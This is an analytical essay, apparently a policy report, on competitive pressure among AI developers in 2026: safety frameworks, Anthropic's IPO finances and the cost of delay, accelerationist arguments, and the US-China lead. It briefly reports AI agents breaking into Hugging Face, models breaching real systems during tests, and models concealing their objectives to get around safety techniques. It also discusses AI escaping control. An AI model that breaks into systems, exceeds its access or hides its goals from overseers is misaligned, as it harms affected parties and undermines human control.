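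Safety frameworks are the best example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted one after Anthropic did, "within a few months" according to Anthropic. Google took eight months and was the third company to publish one, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Other influences included METR, which had proposed the idea, and the British government, which was promoting it by the autumn of 2023. Several governments now require large developers to publish such documents, so it is no longer possible to tell how many would do so voluntarily.

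Anthropic also says that some companies have adopted biological weapons filters similar to its own. Other practices began at other companies. Meta now promises to publish a "model spec", a description of how its models should behave, which OpenAI was already doing.

In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, seven months after Anthropic had recommended "strong arguments" for safety to the whole industry. The timing fits a race to the top, but OpenAI also had a more immediate reason, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Axios reported that Anthropic, after hearing of this, found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Two companies that have had similar accidents may both tighten their rules without copying each other.

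The unconditional promise to pause did not spread. OpenAI required safeguards to be in place, but by 2025 it had added its clause about rivals. Anthropic then made its own promise conditional. This moved the leader closer to its competitors, though it may have acted for its own reasons. The Future of Life Institute concludes that the published frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

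Most of the practices that spread were visible to outsiders and took little time. Anthropic describes the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company has a safety framework, but not whether it would stop training a model halfway. Amodei's mechanism should therefore work well for publishing documents and much less well for giving up a lead. Anthropic has unilaterally begun working with some embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of employees. This will test the mechanism further, because these evaluators can see much more than a job candidate can.

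Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company can pull the others up "with more force", staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That justification is hard to verify because nobody knows how fast the others would have moved if Anthropic had stayed behind. This uncertainty matters because a lead that gives one firm room for caution can also make its rivals hurry to catch up.

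### The dispute with the defence department

In the same month that Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, it refused to lift its restrictions on the US defence department's use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department then blacklisted Anthropic, according to Frontier Voices.

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company had the same red lines as Anthropic. Seventy employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". OpenAI then signed its own agreement with the department that week. In 2023, more than 700 employees had reversed a board decision by threatening to leave, but 70 employees signing a letter could not exert that kind of pressure.

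Frontier Voices presents this as a failure of solidarity, but it also reports that OpenAI accepted terms the department had refused to offer Anthropic, which allows a kinder interpretation. If those terms included real limits on weapons and surveillance, Anthropic lost the customer but helped establish the limits. If they were weaker than what Anthropic had asked for, the department avoided the restrictions by changing supplier. Which interpretation is right depends on what the contract forbids and who can check that the department complies.

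On either interpretation, the department was in a strong position because it could buy from another company. A customer that loses a supplier loses only the difference between that supplier's product and the next best one, while the supplier loses the whole contract. The closer the two companies' models are in quality, the less a refusal hurts the customer. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused the same uses, the department would have had to compromise, use weaker models or build its own. Altman's memo suggests that such a common position was conceivable, but the companies had promised each other nothing, and the department no longer needed Anthropic once it had an agreement with one of its rivals.

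Competition does not explain the penalty, however. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms buys elsewhere. A government can also punish the supplier, and so discourage other companies from refusing its terms. An AI company with no rivals would have had more bargaining power, but the government would still have made the laws it had to follow.

The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which went public nine months later. It also complicates the company's argument that it cannot hold back alone, since it did so in this case and accepted a penalty. Refusing one buyer was probably an easier sacrifice than pausing training, because Anthropic could keep improving Claude and selling it to everyone else. A pause would have given competitors a chance to win over all of its customers.

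## Investors, spending commitments and the pressure for revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It published these figures on November 2 in an amended share registration document, which also shows how much computing power it has agreed to pay for in future years.

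*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for the loss. Anthropic had used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity reserved years ahead. It had also taken $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes most of that to an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Anthropic's existing business roughly covers its costs, so the pressure on it comes mainly from what it has promised to buy.

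### Long commitments and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If quarterly revenue stayed at about $17 billion, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70 billion due, and it also has to pay its staff.

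A developer signs such contracts because data centres take a long time to build. If it reserves too little capacity, it has to rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did over the summer, or turn customers away, while reserving too much means paying for chips it doesn't need. Running short looks worse to a company whose sales have grown twelvefold in a year, so it has reason to err on the high side. Once it has signed, its payments stay the same even if its sales disappoint.

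Anthropic's customers have not matched its spending commitments with commitments of their own. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta has been one of Anthropic's largest customers but wants to rely more on its own models. Lower prices and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, thinks the company can become reliably profitable, but says its filing doesn't show whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

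Anthropic needs its sales to grow over several years, but a bad quarter or a delayed model would not bankrupt it. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Together, these funds would cover more than three years of its spending commitments at the first year's rate. Some of the new capacity will also replace expensive short-term capacity.

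### What a month's delay costs

Delay is still expensive. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% between the second quarter and the third, or about 13.7% a month. If extra safety work pushed the whole sales curve back by one month, each later month would bring in only what the previous month would have. At that growth rate, sales in each of those months would be 12% lower than without the delay (1 − 1/1.137).

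Another quarter of 47% growth would take sales to about $25 billion, and the one-month delay would reduce that by about $3 billion. If growth continued, the company would still be a month behind in the following quarter and would lose another $4.4 billion in sales. Its computing payments would not fall, so most of the lost revenue would come out of profit.

The cost depends on how fast the company is growing:

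| Growth in a quarter | Sales lost through a one-month delay | Loss in a $25 billion quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | $1.1 billion |
| 47% (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026) | 12% | $3.0 billion |
| 144% (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | 26% | $6.4 billion |

Reuters reports that Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which it could reach by growing about 15% a quarter. Waiting therefore costs a developer most when its sales are growing fastest. That may well also be when its models are improving fastest and it has the most to test.

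The example assumes that revenue won't grow until the delayed model is released. Azhar found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, so new releases do matter. But many of those customers would have kept paying for an older model, and some would have found new uses for it, so a delay costs less than 12%. The cost is higher if customers try a competitor's product while they wait and stay with it.

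An AI developer with no competitors would still face much of the cost of a delay if it had signed the same contracts for chips and data centres. Competition adds the risk of losing customers permanently. It is also one reason developers sign these contracts so early, since they compete for the same chips. If all developers delayed for the same month, they would largely avoid losing customers to one another, but each would still have to pay for its data centres.

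Reuters reported on this pressure in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A week later, three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out on September 3. Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the market for business AI, while others thought large companies change suppliers too slowly for Astra to be much of a threat.

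One of the sources said that Anthropic was also weighing the new model's safety. The company introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, but it releases models so often that the timing proves little. The report suggests that executives discussed competitors and investors when considering a release date. It is weaker evidence that either changed the date.

### What Anthropic told its investors

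Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must "balance" their financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. It doesn't promise to put safety first when these conflict. OpenAI's agreement with California goes further by requiring directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions.

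In its S-1, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Mowshowitz found that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

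Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Its writer, Justin Brown, points out that securities law requires a company to warn people who buy its shares, but nobody asks other people whether they accept the risk. Investors who read the warning can demand a lower price or stay away, but bystanders face the same danger without that choice, which makes it an externality. The warnings also protect Anthropic if shareholders later sue, so their length is poor evidence of how much profit it would give up for safety.

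### Borrowed money and falling shares

Anthropic's suppliers are making similar bets. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 according to Tom's Hardware. The four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to Bloomberg figures reported by The Next Web, although that total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they take in.

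Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Anthropic's financing is circular in that Google is one of its largest shareholders and Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Google could lose money on both its Anthropic shares and its data centres.

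Investors had already become nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5% on November 5, and the main index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Yet Anthropic made its record share sale two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall. Some AI businesses were finding it harder to raise money, but the developers that investors thought most likely to win could still raise it.

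If capital does become scarce for everyone, development should slow, but with a lag. Data centres that companies have already paid for will still open, so the drop in new ones will only show a year or more later. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports the prediction of a slowdown. In it, developers with fewer resources reach AGI later, and when many firms are competing, the risk of catastrophe is also lower.

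A shortage of money could make an individual firm more reckless. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion next month and has $8 billion. If it spends the month on testing, it goes bankrupt and its shareholders get nothing. If it launches now, it may earn the missing $2 billion. A 10% chance that the launch ends in disaster barely matters to the shareholders, who would otherwise get nothing. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It applies to companies close to default, especially those with large debts, because lenders can demand repayment on a fixed date and shareholders cannot.

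Anthropic was far from that position in November 2026, with roughly $250 billion available. But according to Reuters, rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive, and Anthropic was debating how to balance spending on new models against profitability. This milder pressure could lead to an earlier launch, or leave less money for training the next model.

### What is meant to resist investors

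Public benefit status gives directors a defence if shareholders complain. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

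But the status allows restraint without requiring much of it. The company decides largely for itself how to measure its benefit to humanity, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue it for striking the balance badly. The listed public benefit corporations before Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, also offer little guidance, because they are far smaller and none sells anything that its own executives think could cause a catastrophe.

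Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the aim as committing the company to safety and responsibility while still letting investors make a profit. The trust holds a special class of shares that pay it nothing but let it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders effectively choose the other three. These shares carry no vote on other matters, so in a dispute over a dangerous model the trust would have to act mainly through the directors it elects.

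In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's trust a better model than OpenAI's, although a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust at the time. Since the listing, outside investors can no longer do so by themselves, because dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven co-founders as well as a majority of voting shareholders.

The change does less to protect the trust from the founders and employees, who together can still overrule it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that they could do this if the trust wanted to delay a model for more tests. Both groups have a lot of money at stake. After the listing, each co-founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The founders have pledged to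 give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal financial motive, but a higher share price would also mean more money for the causes they support.

Outside investors can still influence the company through the share price. If a delay lowers the price, employees lose wealth, job offers become less attractive, and the next funding round raises less. In 2023, when many OpenAI employees were about to sell shares, they showed how much power staff can have against a board.

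Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this kind of reasoning in September to explain why the company would not list in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He may have meant it, but waiting was also easy at the time because Astra was selling well, private investors were still willing to buy, and a competitor was about to test the market by listing first.

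*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that Amodei's concern about AI was genuine but took "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Two months later, on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said that the money put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing, and that it would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models' safety.

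Each of them may be right about a different period. Anthropic's shareholders cannot outvote the founders or ask for their money back, so the company has room to be patient. The pressure comes later, if the share price falls or the company needs to raise more money. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. This counts against the view that public shareholders would immediately make it hurry, but it had just raised more than $100 billion and would not need more soon.

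### Whether safety pays for itself

Safety can also earn money, because businesses pay for reliability they can see for themselves. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over the previous year, and businesses that had already been customers a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then. Anthropic built that business while presenting itself as the careful developer. Its customers may have come for Claude's coding ability rather than Anthropic's caution, but its reputation for caution did not drive them away.

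The cost of delay gives a rough idea of how much testing this demand makes profitable. Suppose a serious failure would drive away customers worth 30% of sales. A month's extra testing costs 12% of sales, so it pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of such a failure by at least 40 percentage points. Three extra days cost about 1.3%, so they need to lower it by only about 4 points. A developer that cares only about revenue will therefore run the quick tests that catch common faults and skip the long ones unless it already has good reason to expect a serious failure.

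Tests for rare catastrophes are among the hardest to justify this way. Lowering the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% could save a great many lives, but in this example it protects only 0.3% of sales, which justifies less than a day's delay. Even if the disaster would destroy the company, halving that risk would justify little more than two days. Insurers might have charged a careless developer for the risk beyond its own losses, but Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

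## Developers' warnings, the accelerationist reply and competition with China

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement written by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but all three companies continued to develop AI.

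Some of these fears predate the companies' products. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

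Amodei's warnings grew more urgent in 2026. In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move as slowly as Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In September he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

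He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time were so weak, he wrote, that using them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Altman also changed his tone after the Hugging Face break-in. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on a podcast in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a researcher on his staff, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

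### Why people who warn also build

Amodei says Anthropic builds AI because others would build it anyway, and do it worse. If Anthropic held back, he argues, the technology would go to authoritarian governments or less careful companies, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how others build. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

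Critics suspect that the warnings help the companies commercially. Saying that a product might end the world can attract customers by making it seem powerful, and frightened legislators may write rules that suit the companies advising them, which is regulatory capture. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei's proposals would require every developer to adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

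The people who warn may also be trapped, because each might prefer a slower industry but see no gain in slowing alone, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Amodei has said in an interview that a halt is impossible because America's adversaries would not join it, and that "many trillions of dollars of capital" are lined up against him when he proposes even slight restraint.

Each explanation predicts something different:

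| Explanation | What a company would do if it were true |
|---|---|
| Others would build it worse | Slow down once its rivals are as careful as it is, or far behind |
| Marketing or capture | Warn customers and officials more than it warns its own staff; seek rules that cost its rivals more |
| A trap | Accept rules that hurt its own business, as long as they bind its rivals too |

Private messages are evidence that developers' warnings are not only marketing. OpenAI's founders wrote to one another about dictatorship and the end of humanity between 2015 and 2017, when they had nothing to sell and no audience. Anthropic's share prospectus also gave existential risk little space, which would be odd if the company thought that warning about it attracted investors.

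The evidence on capture is more mixed. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. A large firm hoping to shut out start-ups would want the rules to cover them. But Karpf objects to Anthropic's advantage over its closest competitors, which an exemption for small firms doesn't reduce.

A company's market position cannot confirm or refute suspicion about its motives if that suspicion would apply whether the company was ahead or behind. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, so a slowdown would protect its lead. But if Anthropic had been behind, critics could have said it wanted a slowdown so that it could catch up.

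A better test would be whether a developer supports a binding rule that would hurt it more than anyone else. It is hard to accuse a developer of marketing when it backs a limit on something it leads in. Even then, all three explanations can hold within one company. Its founders may sincerely think that others would do worse, its sales staff may find the warnings useful, and both groups may be unable to slow the company while its rivals continue.

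### The case for going faster

The best-known accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. He argued that slowing AI down "will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and other causes. He called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

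The accelerationist argument that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths deserves a serious answer, since about 60 million people die each year. If mature AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so the same delay would, on average, save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would need to lower that chance by more than about 0.4 points.

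The argument from lives lost therefore works only if delay barely reduces the risk of extinction, or increases it. Andreessen thinks there is hardly any such risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from June 2023, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error". Somebody who takes the risk seriously could still oppose delay, arguing that it would give a more careless developer the lead. Both sides think AI can do great good. Amodei expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

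The calculation also overestimates how many deaths the kind of slowdown now under discussion would cause. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities, but doctors and scientists keep using the models that already exist, so a year of slower training would cause fewer deaths than a year without AI.

Accelerationists have a stronger argument about power. Any authority that could hold back every developer in the world could also decide who gets AI and on what terms. Andreessen said in December 2024 that officials in the Biden administration had told him and his partner, Ben Horowitz, not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government would work with two or three large companies and control them closely. This is his account of a private meeting, but the danger exists whether or not the account is accurate. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz supports a collective way of steering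 AI but accepts that there are "reasons to worry" about giving any group that ability.

Accelerationists instead want many competitors and freely available AI models, so that nobody gets too far ahead. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more competitors makes catastrophe more likely. A government has to weigh the risk that many competing developers will take too little care against the risk that one developer will have too much power. The models described so far include only the first risk.

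Accelerationists also argue that safety rules protect the leading companies. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials ought to ask whom it would benefit. A compliance department that costs $5 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in a quarter, but could put a start-up with 20 employees out of business. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and Horowitz made this case on behalf of small firms, which are the kind they invest in. Applying a rule only above a certain size answers much of the objection, though it leaves companies just above the threshold worse off than the largest ones.

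In August 2025 Sacks also wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the best models were bunched together and none had improved itself and left the others behind. They were still fairly close in late 2026, but if Amodei is right that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer, the part of Sacks's forecast about self-improvement now looks wrong.

Forecasts like this partly explain why the dispute is so heated. Mowshowitz observes that opponents of pacing want AI to go "fast", but the speed they have in mind is much slower than the one supporters of pacing fear. He quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour. People who don't expect AI to accelerate that much naturally see pacing as a slowdown too.

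Karpf, who studies the statements of technology executives, is sometimes grouped with the accelerationists because he attacks the same companies. He and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of shaping rules to suit itself, but Sacks wanted fewer rules, while Karpf wants officials to write them and enforce them with large fines. Karpf thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He points out that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. Critics like Karpf are closer to Amodei on the danger of commercial competition than either is to Andreessen.

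### How long America could slow down

Competition with China is the argument most often made against slowing down, including by people who disagree about nearly everything else. Leavy (2026) uses it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* to reject Amodei's proposal. Amodei himself uses it to argue that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He expects those projects to run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they survive them, to be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

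American companies can delay reaching a given capability only by as long as their lead over Chinese companies before they lose that lead, however they spread out the delay. Suppose they lead by six months and the Chinese companies keep moving at the Americans' original speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 12 months. If they drop to three-quarters speed, it takes 24 months. In both cases, the Americans reach the capability they have at that point six months later than they would have at full speed.

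So the size of the lead matters a great deal. Most estimates compare closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of these are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of attempts, measured by how long a person would need. Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) averages the lag over 18 benchmarks. In October, the research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

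| What the measure compares | Date in 2026 | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall benchmark score (Raschka) | December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, cited by Mozilla | September | About 4 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | September | 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | June | Just under 5 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October | 6 to 7 months |

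A general index combines many skills, and a developer can do well on it by training for its kinds of question. Hacking is a narrower skill and closer to what worries defence ministries. A country could therefore be three months behind in AI for office work but six months behind in AI for attacking networks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against tracking the gap over time with one set of tests, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed.

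Dborin's work shows how misleading a single index can be. In June he drew a trend line through one headline index, which projected that the gap would close on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of three months. Dborin had not believed the projection himself, because the average over all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat.

None of these figures directly measures the gap between the two countries. They leave out models that companies keep to themselves, and Alibaba has sold some of its strongest models without releasing the weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far as Kimi, but that does not mean the United States trails China.

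A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leading model is. Task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months means that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If task length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. As progress speeds up, giving up a lead of a few months means losing a larger advantage.

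The measurements suggest an American lead of roughly three to seven months. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. By his own rule, American companies can't take that long unless they lengthen their lead or China slows down too. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible American lead.

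### Whether the lead is fixed

Some of Chinese developers' progress probably comes from American work, so the arithmetic's assumption that they will keep their speed whatever the Americans do is doubtful. A developer can train a model on a better model's answers (distillation) or steal the better model's weights. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

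The same dependence makes the lead fragile. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take much of it overnight by theft or distillation. Parrack thinks a slower pace would give American companies time to secure their systems. On that view, some of the months that the lead allows for safety work would also help protect the lead.

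Parrack also thinks that counting months misses America's real advantage, which is about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. The leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models. It could then work at little more than half speed and still keep up.

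He applies the same reasoning to the use of AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and America has 9. If China puts half a unit into research and America matches it, America has 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5.

The record so far gives some reason to doubt Parrack's case. If American laboratories did research almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown, but Dborin found that the average lag hardly changed in two years. Copying may help followers enough to offset the leaders' extra chips. Parrack's case is stronger for the future, when AI does more of the research and chips can substitute for researchers. It also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China, and on China not pooling its computing power in one project while American companies divide theirs.

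Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, questions what a lead in AI is for. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, engineers, factories and electricity as well as software. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capability would let one country dominate the other, and for how long. He also notices that Amodei expects AI to obey the Chinese state when writing about China, despite fearing in his writing on safety that it will escape human control.

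### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments began discussing AI accidents in 2026. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an AI incident alert system, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He kept chip export controls out of the talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the idea at their Washington summit later that week, although the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

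*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' official texts. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. The Chinese text is nearly identical but uses "AI" in both places. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

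Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*). At the summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

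A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow either side down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and didn't agree on the first limits on their long-range missiles until 1972. The AI channel may still affect the pace of development, because two parties in a stag hunt need to know what the other is doing, and officials who already discuss accidents can more easily begin discussing speed.

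Both governments have also been tightening control over their own technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published after the Shenzhen summit, listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the truce. On October 16 China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft rules would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The rules would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

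If the final rules lead Chinese companies to keep their best models at home, the measured lag of open-weight models will grow even though American companies have gained no ground. American officials will then find it harder to know how much of a lead they could give up.

### Whether racing serves a country's own interest

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, on grounds of national self-interest alone, that racing is a bad bet for a country even if its rival races. The China argument usually assumes that a country in this position gains by racing. That view rests on four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everybody else, a country's security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept all four at first in making their case against racing.

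They list five kinds of catastrophe that racing makes more likely. AI could escape control, or its owners could use it to seize power. A country could start a war to avoid losing the race. Rapid disruption could bring institutions down one after another, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer ran anything. Technical work on making AI obey its makers addresses only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

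Speed also hurts the technical work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. A test that finds a model dangerous is also of little use to a government or company that feels unable to stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the country that comes first would dominate the others. A country whose AI is far ahead might, but one with a slight lead probably wouldn't, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres to stay close. A lead of three to seven months looks small by this standard. It could become large very quickly if AI began to improve itself, but they reply that this is also when the leading country is most likely to lose control of its own systems.

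They sum up each stage of the argument with payoffs for two countries. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | A country races alone | A country holds back alone | Both race |
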